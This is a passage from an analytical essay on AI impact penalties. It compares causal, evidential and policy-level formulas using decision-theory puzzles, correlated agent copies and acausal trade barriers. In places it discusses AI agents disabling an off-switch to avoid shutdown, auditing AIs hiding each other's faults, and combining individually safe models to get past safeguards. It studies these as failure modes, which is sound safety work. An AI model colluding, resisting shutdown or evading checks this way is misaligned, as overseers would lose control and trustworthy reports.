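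For the fault reporter, the policy-level penalty agrees with the causal penalty rather than the evidential one. Replacing "report when the sensors indicate a fault" with "never report" leaves the fault rate unchanged, so the policy-level penalty is zero. The policy-level and evidential penalties agree when the correlation between the action and Y comes from the agent's rule influencing both. If the correlation comes from something else, such as a fault that triggers the report and also does the damage, setting the rule removes the correlation.

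There is a simple formula for the case where nobody responds to the rule. The rule then changes Y only on occasions when the agent acts, so

policy-level difference = P(A = a) × effect on the treated

At the dam, the controller opened the spillway on 18% of days and the effect on the treated was −27.5, so the policy-level difference is 0.18 × −27.5 = −4.95. The controller therefore reduces average daily damage by 4.95 compared with one that never opens the spillway. When people respond to the rule, their response adds another term, which is 900 in the evacuation case.

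Two different experiments would measure the two causal quantities. MacDermott and colleagues note that a trial for causal decision theory must assign actions in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, while a trial for the policy version assigns decision rules. If the designer overrides the agent after the office has made its forecast, the measured effect will be 1. If the designer installs a randomly chosen rule before the office inspects the agent, the measured effect will be 901.

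### Functional decision theory and what the agent sees

The policy-level penalty resembles functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. A functional decision theorist asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that the same procedure may also determine what a predictor expects. MacDermott and colleagues express this as choosing the rule d that maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d)], with two additions.

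One addition is a "logical" notion of causation, under which changing a procedure's output changes it everywhere the procedure runs. This matters for copies of an agent but not for a single agent and its predictor, where ordinary causation from the rule to the forecast is enough. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to measure the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle.

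The other addition is that the agent does not condition on what it observes, which decision theorists call being updateless. Suppose the agent can see whether the office has emptied the district. Its action is then no further evidence about the evacuation, so the evidential penalty falls to 1 and the agent acts regardless of what it sees. An office that can predict this will usually evacuate. To avoid this, the agent has to average over everything it might have seen. Comparing rules while still conditioning on the observation doesn't help, because the observation fixes the forecast.

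This raises a difficulty about what the office is predicting. If the agent follows the rule "demolish only if the district is still full", any forecast of whether it will act turns out wrong, because the evacuation changes its choice. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such contradictions by having the predictor forecast the response to one particular observation. Let the office forecast whether the agent would act on seeing an empty district, again with 95% accuracy:

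| Rule | Chance of evacuation | Displaced people, on average | Policy-level R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never demolish | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always demolish | 95% | 951 | 901 | −80.1 |
| Demolish only if the district is full | 5% | 50.95 | 0.95 | 9.4 |

With a policy-level penalty, the agent follows the last rule. It earns nearly the whole reward, and the office seldom evacuates the district. But 5% of the time the office evacuates by mistake, and the agent sees that the district is empty and still does nothing, even though holding back can now spare only the caretaker. A causal decision theorist would call that irrational. Someone choosing the rule in advance would reply that without this restraint, the agent would find the district empty nineteen times as often.

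### What the forecast depends on

Sjölander offers a way to settle part of the argument by asking a policy-maker's question: which decision theory would give the best average result if one could install it in a whole population? In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which installing causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, installing causal decision theory gains x and loses Δ × z on average. It does better if

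Δ < x / z

With the usual sums, x / z is 0.001. Sjölander gives examples of what a predictor might use. Age, sex and education do not depend on which theory someone follows, so a predictor that uses only those has a Δ of zero. Eye movements, body language and neural activity might depend on the theory.

The same calculation works for the evacuation if the designer values displaced people at the rate set by μ. Installing a causal penalty instead of an evidential one gains 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 from the demolition and loses 0.1 × 1,000 × Δ = 100Δ from additional evacuations, so the causal penalty does better if Δ is below 0.099.

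If the office reads each agent's code and is right 95% of the time, Δ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the evidential penalty does much better. Suppose instead that the office looks only at who manufactured the agent. It can still be right 95% of the time, because some manufacturers nearly always build agents that demolish and others almost never do. If one designer at one of these firms changes the penalty, the forecast stays the same, so Δ is zero and the causal penalty does better. The evidential penalty is 901 in both cases, because it depends only on the forecaster's accuracy. The policy-level penalty is 901 if the office reads the code and 1 if it checks only the manufacturer.

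This also shows why the policy-level penalty has to set the rule rather than condition on it. Conditioning on "always demolish" would still be evidence that the manufacturer is one the office distrusts, and would give 901. MacDermott and colleagues say that conditioning on the rule seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. The manufacturer case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the manufacturer in place of the lesion, and it seems well defined.

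Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that real forecasts of people's choices would work like the manufacturer lookup. A predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and check how members of each category had chosen before. Even modest accuracy would make the two decision theories disagree. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership, library loans or bowling scores. The townspeople don't know which of these it uses or how any of them relates to their choice. Neal argues that if they knew all the causal links, they would see that they should take both boxes, so they should take both even without that knowledge.

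Neal's impersonal version removes the individual forecast. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. People who take both boxes then always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, so one-boxers can't argue that taking one box makes them richer.

An office could treat agents in the same way, evacuating if most agents of a certain kind demolish. Suppose a designer knows only that the share is either 95% or 5%, and considers these equally likely. By Bayes' rule, learning that one such agent acts makes it 95% likely that most of them do:

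0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

The evidential penalty is again 901, although no one has made any forecast about this particular agent.

Predictions from past behaviour can also fail when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two different internal models can fit all of an AI's observed behaviour equally well and still lead to different decisions in new conditions. It calls an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if an outsider can rule out at least one of its options. An office that has only watched an agent in familiar districts may be unable to rule out either demolition or inaction in a new one, in which case the office's 95% record would be little evidence that its next forecast is right.

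Software agents also face predictors that can inspect them directly. In an experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Moving from never to always taking one box raises this by 2α − 1, which is Sjölander's Δ for this predictor. Taking both boxes was the best policy when α was below 0.55, and the agent consistently found the best policy at each level of accuracy. The threshold for the evacuation is almost the same. If the office reads the agent's policy in this way, Δ exceeds 0.099 when the office's accuracy is above 54.95%.

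That predictor responds in proportion to p, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, but Sjölander shows that randomising can be best when the response is uneven. Suppose the office evacuates with probability 0.95 if the agent is more likely than not to act, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. An agent that demolishes 49% of the time gets almost half the reward with no increase in evacuations, and its policy-level penalty is only 0.49.

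### A forecaster that runs the agent

Neal thinks that near-perfect forecasts of people would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts, and that the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were in a simulation. In that case, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. A participant has an even chance of being the real person, for whom leaving the second box costs $1,000, or the simulated one, whose choice puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. The expected causal gain from taking one box is

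0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to get the money. A participant who didn't care what happened to the real person after a simulation ended would go back to taking both boxes.

Neal points out that quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a human brain. A program is easy to copy, though, and if its surroundings are also artificial, a predictor could run the copy on a faster computer and forecast the original's choice perfectly. Neal adds that the right choice for an AI might differ from the right choice for a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program count as two minds.

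In the evacuation case, suppose the office runs a copy of the agent and evacuates if the copy acts. Let the penalty's model give equal chances to being in the real agent or the copy. In the real agent, acting displaces one person. In the copy, it causes the evacuation of 1,000. The causal penalty is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5

Only a real demolition earns the reward, so acting scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 500.5 = −45.05. The agent does nothing, as it would with an evidential penalty.

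The result depends on where the designer computes the penalty. If the penalty is part of the agent's code, the office copies it too, and the calculation has to account for the possibility that it is running in the copy. If a separate system computes the penalty for the deployed agent alone, that system can treat the action as real, and the causal penalty is 1. Two designers could therefore use the same formula and causal graph of the district and still build agents that behave differently.

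Randomising becomes attractive again when the predictor runs several simulations. If it runs three and goes by the majority, Neal calculates that a participant does best by taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which raises the expected payoff by eight cents. In the evacuation case, the equivalent agent demolishes about 1.7% of the time. It gains a little from this because the office evacuates only if at least two of the three simulated copies demolish.

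### Death in Damascus

In all these versions of the evacuation, the causal penalty for acting doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do, as long as the designer keeps the penalty's model separate from the agent. A small change to the forecaster's behaviour makes the penalty depend on the agent's inclinations.

The standard example in decision theory comes from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, but Death is waiting there because Death's appointment book forecasts where each person will be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to stay in Damascus, but as soon as he decides to stay, he has reason to leave.

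In an invented version with an impact penalty, an agent can enter a north site, enter a south site or stay out. A forecaster places equipment worth 100 at whichever site it expects the agent to enter, and places none if it expects the agent to stay out. The agent destroys any equipment at the site it enters. Whichever option the agent chooses, the forecaster is right 90% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two options. The reward for entering either site is 70 and μ is 1.

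Staying out does no damage. Entering a site is evidence that the equipment is there. Given entry, the probability that it is there is 0.9, so the evidential penalty is 90. Entering scores 70 − 90 = −20, so the agent stays out.

The causal penalty depends on where the equipment probably is already. If the penalty's model gives probability n to the agent entering the north site, the chance that the forecaster chose that site is 0.05 + 0.85n. The causal penalty for entering it is therefore

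R = 5 + 85n

If the agent is almost sure to stay out, the penalty is 5 at either site, so entering scores 65. If it is sure to enter the north site, the penalty there rises to 90, while the penalty at the south site stays at 5. If it has a one-half probability of entering each site, the penalty at each is 47.5 and entering scores 22.5. The causal penalty never makes the agent stay out, because the probabilities of entering the two sites can't both be above one half. At least one site therefore always has a penalty of 47.5 or less, well below the reward of 70.

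But if the agent's choice stays predictable, the expected damage is 90 whichever site it enters. The causal penalty is at most 47.5, and sometimes only 5.

At the dam, the causal penalty was the stable one because the controller's habits don't affect the weather. They do affect a forecaster. Suppose a designer recomputes the penalty from the agent's record in the previous round of operation, while the forecaster inspects the agent's current rule:

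| Round | Record from previous round | R for north site | R for south site | Agent enters | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stayed out | 5 | 5 | North | 90 |
| 2 | Entered north | 90 | 5 | South | 90 |
| 3 | Entered south | 5 | 90 | North | 90 |

The agent alternates between the sites indefinitely. The sites are tied in the first round, so it could equally have started with the south. Its score in every round is 65 according to the penalty's model, but −20 if one subtracts the expected damage.

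Some philosophers require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning it still looks best to someone who has just decided on it. None of the three options is ratifiable under the causal penalty. The stable state is an even mixture of the two sites, where neither looks better.

Neal describes how an indecisive person might reach such a mixture in a two-stage variant of Newcomb's problem with the same kind of instability. The person has a button that switches their provisional choice, and a hidden timer makes the choice final at an unknown moment. Each choice looks worse as soon as they settle on it, so they keep pressing the button, and the final choice is effectively random. A predictor that uses categories can't forecast when the last press will come. Neal concludes that no realistic method could produce this variant, because the predictor would lose its accuracy, and wonders whether the same is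 true of other unstable problems.

If that happened at the two sites, the forecaster could only guess between them, expected damage would fall to 47.5, and the causal penalty for a torn agent would be correct. But if a program breaks ties with a pseudorandom number generator, someone who has copied the generator's starting value can predict its choice. The forecaster can then still be right 90% of the time, and the damage stays at 90.

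The policy-level penalty is stable because the designer computes it separately for each rule. It is 90 for always entering the north site, 90 for always entering the south site, 0 for staying out, and 47.5 for tossing a coin the forecaster can't predict. With a reward of 70, the agent chooses the coin. That is the best rule by the designer's weights, but it is strange for a safety measure to encourage an agent to make itself hard to predict.

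Unstable choices can also cost a causal decision-maker money. Neal discusses Oesterheld and Conitzer's "adversarial offer", in which a buyer can pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not take. A causal buyer reasons that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50, and buys that one. If the seller predicts each choice correctly 90% of the time, the box the buyer takes holds $3 only 10% of the time, so it is worth 30 cents on average.

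### Should the penalty count predicted reactions?

One reason to count evacuations prompted by a forecast is that the causal penalty otherwise depends, oddly, on their timing. Suppose the civil defence office waits for the demolition and then moves 1,000 people. The demolition causes the evacuation, so the causal penalty is 1,001. If the office instead moves them a day earlier because it forecasts the demolition, the penalty is 1. The difference is unlikely to matter to the people who have to leave home. The designer also chose the agent's rule before either date, and could have prevented most of these evacuations by choosing a different rule.

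Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives another reason to doubt that one should always hold the past fixed. In an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, someone who is certain of determinism has to bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, determines that they will not raise their arm.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
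|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in both columns, so a causal decision theorist who treats yesterday as fixed raises it. But raising it guarantees that the proposition is false and loses $1, while keeping it down guarantees that the agent wins $1. Kment concludes that people should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts they can't affect determine their action, and causally on the assumption that such facts don't. An option's overall value is then the average of its evidential and causal values, weighted by how likely one thinks each assumption is.

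Applied to the evacuation, a weight of w on determination gives a penalty of

R = 901w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 900w

if the office is equally accurate on both assumptions. With a reward of 10 and μ at 0.1, the agent acts only if w is below 0.11. A deterministic program whose inputs are already fixed would have a w close to 1, so Kment's rule would give it almost the full evidential penalty. It would do so even if the office looked only at the manufacturer, where Sjölander's test favours the causal penalty.

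The main argument against counting predicted reactions is that it allows outsiders to block the agent. Suppose a town council dislikes the demolition for reasons unrelated to safety. It announces that it will move L people out of the district if it expects the agent to act, and its forecasts are 95% accurate. The evidential penalty for acting is then 0.9L + 1. The agent gives up once 0.1 × (0.9L + 1) exceeds 10, so a threat to move more than 110 people is enough. Once the agent gives up, the council has to carry out the threat only when it wrongly expects the agent to act, which happens 5% of the time.

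The designer could lower μ to make the agent less sensitive to threats, but if the threat is to move 1,000 people, the agent acts only if μ is below 10 / 901, or about 0.011. With μ that low, it would also displace 900 people directly for the same reward. The causal penalty leaves out reactions to forecasts, but it still counts the reactions to an AI's actions that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, so a council that waits until the agent has acted can still block the agent.

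A policy-level penalty can make the agent resist some threats, depending on why the council makes them. Suppose the council threatens the agent only if it expects the agent to give in, and this expectation is always correct. An agent with the rule "demolish regardless of threats" then receives no threat and displaces one person. An agent that gives in to threats does receive one. It does nothing, but an average of 50 people still have to move because the council's later forecast is wrong 5% of the time. The policy-level penalty is 1 for ignoring threats and 50 for giving in, so the agent ignores them. This works only if the designer compares the rules from before the threat. If the penalty's model takes the threat as given, the penalty for acting is 901 and the agent gives in.

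If the council is really afraid of the demolition, it will move people whenever it expects one, whether or not the agent responds to threats. The policy-level penalty for ignoring the council is then 901. A designer who wants the agent to respect real fear but resist a bluff has to include the council's motives in the penalty's model, but a bluffing council has an incentive to appear afraid.

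## What if other systems' choices are correlated with the agent's?

The civil defence office had to forecast what the agent would do, but another copy of the agent will tend to make the same choice without a forecast, because it runs the same program. A company that deploys many copies of one agent therefore makes their choices correlated, even if the copies have no contact with each other.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent can each take an action that adds one unit of damage, and the copies always choose alike. Total damage is 1,000 when a given copy acts and 0 when it does nothing, so the evidential penalty for that copy's action is 1,000. The causal penalty is 1, because intervening on that copy doesn't change what the other 999 do.

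The copies may receive different inputs and agree only most of the time. Suppose each other copy acts with probability 0.9 if this one acts and 0.2 if it does not. Expected damage is then 1 + 999 × 0.9 = 900.1 given action and 999 × 0.2 = 199.8 given inaction. The evidential penalty is about 700 and the causal penalty is still 1. In general, if n agents each do damage d by acting,

evidential difference = d + (n − 1) × d × c

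where c is the probability that another agent acts given that this one does, minus the probability that it acts given that this one does not. For perfect copies c is 1, and for unrelated agents it is 0.

The larger figure is not always the safer one to use. Suppose each copy earns a task reward of 10 for acting, and the penalty weight μ is 1. Under the causal penalty, each copy scores 9 for acting, so they all act, producing 10,000 in reward and 1,000 in damage. Acting is the better choice by the designer's own weights. Under the evidential penalty, perfect copies all do nothing, because each would score 10 − 1,000 = −990 for acting. The evidential penalty gets this wrong because each copy's score includes the damage done by every copy but only its own reward.

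### Harm that needs many copies

The causal penalties add up to the total damage in this case only because every copy adds the same amount, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that there is no damage unless at least 500 copies act, in which case an electricity network fails, causing damage of 100,000. If all 1,000 act, holding one back still leaves 999, so each copy's causal penalty is 0. With no penalty to deter them, all the copies act and the network fails. The evidential penalty for perfect copies is 100,000, which is more than enough to stop them.

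With imperfect copies, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 are not enough to determine the evidential penalty, which also depends on how the other copies' choices are related to each other. If the others choose independently given this copy's choice, about 899 of them act when it acts and about 200 when it doesn't, and the penalty is close to 100,000. If the others all make the same choice, the network fails with probability 0.9 when this copy acts and 0.2 when it doesn't, and the penalty is 70,000.

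The causal penalty depends on the chance that exactly 499 other copies act, since this copy makes a difference only in that case. Suppose each copy acts at random with probability p. At p = 0.5 that chance is about 2.5%. At p = 0.6 it is less than one in ten billion, although the network is almost certain to fail. The causal penalty outweighs the reward of 10 only if p is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Copies that start with a low p, and raise it as long as the reward exceeds the penalty, would settle near 0.45, where the network fails less than one time in a thousand. If they started above 0.55, they would drift towards always acting.

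An obvious remedy is to charge each copy an equal share of the joint damage:

| | Causal penalty | Evidential penalty | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy adds 1 | 1 (acts) | 1,000 (does nothing) | 1 (acts) |
| 100,000 once 500 act | 0 (acts) | 100,000 (does nothing) | 100 (does nothing) |

The equal share leads to the better outcome in both rows, but it can fail when harm grows smoothly with the number of agents contributing to it. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer simulated 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, which was dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. Agents that received an equal share of their night's enjoyment did worst. Agents that all received the total enjoyment did better, and agents that received only the difference their own attendance made to the total reached the best possible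 result. An extra guest on a crowded night makes the evening worse for everyone else, but under an equal share that guest bears only a small part of the loss.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) combines the two ideas. In its example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf is harmless, but several in the same corridor block the human workers. A central monitor computes the joint penalty and divides all of it among the robots. A robot's share is larger the more it could have reduced the penalty by acting differently on its own, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf, but a constant in the formula keeps every share above zero. If all 1,000 copies overload the network, none could have prevented the failure alone, so the formula assigns each of them a penalty of 100.

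In a test with two mobile robots, the rate of side-effect encounters was 40.3% without any penalty, 38.9% when each robot was penalized only for its own contribution, and 10.3% with divided blame. Part of that improvement may have come from the divided-blame version also learning to extend its penalties to situations the robots had not yet met.

### A series of low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein end their paper with a related worry, that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their individual decisions even if no single AI does. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern in groups of language-model agents that over-draw a shared energy supply, and attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of repeated actions rather than to any one of them.

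Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* explains how. To make an AI behave as if an event had twice its actual odds, the designer doubles the AI's utility in the worlds where the event happens. This doubles the differences in utility between its options in those worlds, which affects its choices exactly as doubling the odds would. The method requires that the AI be unable to influence the event. Multiplying the AI's utility by zero in every world where the other AIs are on makes it act as if they were off, while its beliefs stay accurate. A commenter objected that if this always produces the same behaviour as false beliefs, it can hardly be safe where false beliefs are dangerous. Armstrong conceded that it had mainly felt safer, and later added that changing one probability means keeping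 many related ones consistent, a problem that changing the utility avoids.

Indifference blocks one route to a large joint impact. An AI that doesn't care about worlds with a successor in them gains nothing by leaving a half-built machine for the successor to finish. But indifference doesn't prevent harm that accumulates from many separate actions. If each of the 1,000 copies acts as if the other 999 were off, each calculates that a single action can't overload the network, so they all act and together overload it.

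The patch can even remove a protection that the causal penalty provides. Suppose the copies take turns and can see how many have acted. The 500th copy's causal penalty is 100,000, so it doesn't act, and neither does any copy after it. With the patch, the 500th copy ignores the previous 499 and overloads the network. The designer could use the same technique to make every copy assume that exactly 499 others are acting, and then none would act. That requires knowing the threshold, and it also stops the first few copies, whose actions would have been harmless.

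Elsewhere in the same paper, Armstrong and Levinstein use indifference to produce a large impact on purpose. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one, and make each care only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks a second coordinate. Alice and Bob can therefore each give the right coordinate without any expected impact, and because both do, the laser hits the asteroid.

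If Alice took Bob's answer into account, her causal penalty would cover the whole deflection, since the laser would miss without her, and the same would be true of Bob. A causal penalty therefore covers a joint effect when every contribution is necessary, but not when there are more contributors than the effect needs. With indifference, the penalty doesn't cover the joint effect in either case.

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that this arrangement still rules out harmful effects, such as an AI hiding something dangerous in its coordinate. It does rule out harm that one AI could do while the other is off, but harm that needs both AIs passes the test for the same reason that the deflection does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns about an ordinary version of this problem, in which someone gets around models' individual safeguards by combining models that are each safe when evaluated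 alone.

Armstrong's original post on the laser, *high impact from low impact*, also points out that Alice could build a second agent that behaves well if Bob is off and wildly if he is on, and she would not be penalised for it. A commenter added that an AI which acts as if the asteroid will strike has no reason to avoid harms that would come later. For example, it might run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, recruiting only people who wouldn't withdraw their money before the impact. The two-AI scheme also fails if the AIs are robots that can move around. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. They call indifference a patch for the series problem, and observe that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

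### When doing nothing means that another agent acts

Agents' choices can also be negatively correlated. Suppose a dispatcher gives a job to one of two agents each day, with equal probability. Whichever agent gets the job does it, causing damage of 100. The penalty's model has no record of the assignments.

If this agent acts, damage is 100. If it does nothing, the other agent must have had the job, so damage is still 100. The evidential penalty is therefore 0, and both agents can keep doing damage every working day without penalty.

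To compute the causal penalty, suppose that doing the job twice does twice the damage. If an intervention makes this agent act, expected damage is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150. If an intervention keeps it idle, expected damage is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. The causal penalty is the difference, 100, which is the damage the agent does. The effect on the treated is also 100, but in the evidential difference a selection term of −100 cancels it.

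A signed evidential penalty can even reward the agent for doing damage. If the other agent is clumsier and does damage of 150, this agent's evidential difference for taking the job is −50. Adding the assignment to the model's inputs would correct this, provided the agent sometimes stays idle when it has the job.

The causal figure of 100 assumes that the job stays undone if the agent refuses. If the dispatcher would instead pass it to the other agent, refusing an assigned job saves nothing, just as Alice's restraint would not have saved Bob's golf clubs while Eve was waiting to steal them. The effect on the treated is then 0, but the causal penalty falls only to 150 − 100 = 50, because on half of all days the intervention makes this agent do a job that the other agent is already doing.

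### Armstrong's trade barrier

Correlated agents can also help one another without any contact, which researchers call acausal trade. Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* describes two AIs, Clippy, which wants paperclips, and Stapley, which wants staples. They can't communicate or affect each other. Each can cooperate by making ten of the items the other wants, or defect by making one of the items it wants itself. The AIs are identical apart from their goals and locations, and both know this, so each reasons that they will make the same choice. They cooperate because each gets ten of the items it wants if both cooperate, but only one if both defect.

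Armstrong breaks the agreement with a random switch like the one in the impact penalty. Let X be the nearly certain event that turns Clippy on, and let p be the number of paperclips. Clippy's new utility is

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

and Stapley's utility changes in the same way, with a switch of its own.

If both cooperate, Clippy gets ten paperclips. But Stapley would have made those ten even if Clippy had never been turned on, since Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so p′ is 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip, and there would have been none without it. That makes p′ 1 − 0 = 1, which is higher than for cooperating, so both AIs now defect.

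The subtracted term varies with Clippy's decision, even though nothing Clippy does can affect a world in which it never came on. This is because Clippy's decision is evidence about Stapley's, and Stapley is active in that world too. If the designer fixed the term at 10 regardless of the decision, cooperating would score 0 and defecting would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the trade would still happen.

The same holds when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose Stapley cooperates with probability 0.9 if Clippy cooperates and 0.2 if Clippy defects. Without the barrier, cooperating is worth 9 paperclips to Clippy and defecting is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The barrier subtracts 9 from the value of cooperating and 2 from the value of defecting, which leaves 0 and 1, the number of paperclips Clippy makes itself in each case.

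Designers of cooperative systems usually avoid a baseline that changes with the agent's own choice. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* considers agents whose score is the group's total minus a reference term. If that term doesn't depend on the agent's choice, any choice that raises the agent's score also raises the total. Armstrong's reference term does depend on the agent's choice, and each AI ends up with one item it wants instead of ten.

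The barrier is meant to cause that loss. Acausal trade could undermine several of Armstrong's proposals for controlling AI, which need AIs to work against each other. Suppose two AIs audit each other's work, and each gains 10 if the other hides its faults and 1 for reporting the other's faults. Their incentives are the same as Clippy's and Stapley's, so they hide each other's faults without a barrier and report them with one. In the electricity network, however, the designer wants the copies to hold back together, and a barrier would remove each copy's reason to do so.

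One reader of *Acausal trade barriers* objected that the result is a tautology, since anyone who rewrites the utility functions can make the agents defect. Armstrong answered that the designer doesn't have to know what the trade is worth, because the formula subtracts the gains from trade, whatever they are, and leaves the gains from direct action.

Another reader suspected that the formula only moves the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of X. Armstrong thought that an event such as a button failing to turn on the AI is much easier to define than an identity. The reader also saw an incentive for Clippy to replace other agents with its own subagents. The formula does create this incentive, because ten paperclips add ten to p′ if they come from a machine that Clippy built in Stapley's place, but nothing if they come from Stapley.

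A third reader asked whether the barrier just makes an agent behave like a causal decision theorist, and when the two would act differently. Another comment, about agents that can check whether Clippy exists, suggests an answer. Suppose Stapley can see whether Clippy is on, and makes paperclips only if it is. Then E(p | ¬X) is 0, so mutual cooperation is again worth 10 to Clippy and the two agents trade again. A causal decision theorist in Clippy's position would still defect, because Stapley responds to whether Clippy is on, not to what Clippy chooses.

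### One switch or many

The same subtraction can be applied to damage. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has its own random switch, and each copy's penalty compares the expected damage given its decision with what that damage would have been had its switch kept it off. The other copies stay on in this baseline, and the copy's decision is evidence about theirs. Alternatively, a single switch could keep all the copies off.

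| | Separate switches: acts | Separate switches: does nothing | Shared switch: acts | Shared switch: does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copies, 1 unit each | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Imperfect copies (0.9 and 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 900.1 | 199.8 |
| Perfect copies, network fails at 500 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Dispatcher's two agents | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With separate switches, the additional penalty for acting in every row is the causal penalty for a single copy. With a shared switch, it is the evidential penalty, because the baseline no longer contains another copy whose choice could cancel out. The shared switch prevents the network failure, but in the last row it penalizes an idle agent for its colleague's job and gives neither agent a reason to refuse.

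The shared switch also suits the series of low-impact AIs. If each AI adds one unit of damage, the 300th AI's own baseline already includes the 299 units from its predecessors. A baseline in which the whole series stayed off includes none of that damage, so the penalty grows as the damage accumulates.

A shared switch changes a copy's choice only if the forecast with the switch on lets the other copies' actions vary with its own. Suppose the copy intervenes on its own action and assumes the other 999 will act regardless. Damage to the network and the penalty under the shared switch are then both 100,000 whether or not it acts. To count the joint effect, either the copy must condition on its action or the designer must use a policy-level penalty that changes the rule in every copy at once.

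Wolpert and colleagues' method has the same adjustable scope but doesn't use a random event. Their score, named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, is the group's total minus what the total would be if some set of agents had their states fixed at zero. The set can be a single agent or a large group. Higher scores are guaranteed to improve the whole only if the agents in the set don't affect anyone outside it, so they recommend grouping together the agents that affect each other most.

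Correlated agents may come from different designers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in simulated financial markets and finds that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Using more providers therefore does little to prevent correlated failures.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents on the electricity network belong to one company and 500 to another, and all 1,000 make the same choice. Each company has one shared switch for its own 500. If one company's agents stay off, the other company's 500 still overload the network, so the penalty is 0 for every agent at both companies. This is the same threshold problem as before, but between companies instead of copies. A switch for all 1,000 would solve it, but neither company can install one. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier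 Systems* recommends that regulators audit correlations across the whole population of models, much as financial regulators monitor risks that many banks share.

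## Which version do existing methods and trained agents compute?

Most researchers who have built a working impact penalty never had to choose between the causal and evidential formulas. Their programs predict what happens if the agent acts and what happens if it does nothing, and how they make those predictions determines which version they compute. The penalty is causal if the designer supplies an accurate simulator, but it can be evidential if the program learns its predictions from records of an agent's behaviour, even though nobody intended that.

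### Simulators and Q-values

For relative reachability, let s be the agent's actual state, s′ the baseline state and V_x(s) how easily the agent can get from s to x, where 1 means it is already there and 0 means it can never get there. The penalty is the average over all possible states x of

max(V_x(s′) − V_x(s), 0)

so only losses of reachability count. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues obtained s′ from a perfect model of the environment, which returns the next state for any given state and action.

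Attainable utility preservation uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Turner and colleagues gave their agent 30 random auxiliary reward functions and computed

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

They then divided this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards would not matter. Naiff and Goel observe that the baseline is not random. Q-values average over chance events, so this penalty compares two expected values rather than two individual histories.

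Comparing Q-values immediately after an action can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step gets a penalty of only 1, because an agent that idles now could still disable it at the next step. At Turner and colleagues' discount rate, comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 250. They therefore simulated idling after each option, as in the shopping robot's forecast, up to the ninth step.

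Replacing an action in a simulator is an intervention. A simulator is a function that takes a state, an action and random noise and returns the next state, so the designer can change the action to ∅ without changing the state or the noise. The function doesn't include P(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, which is the factor that the do-operator deletes.

### What the gridworld tests could detect

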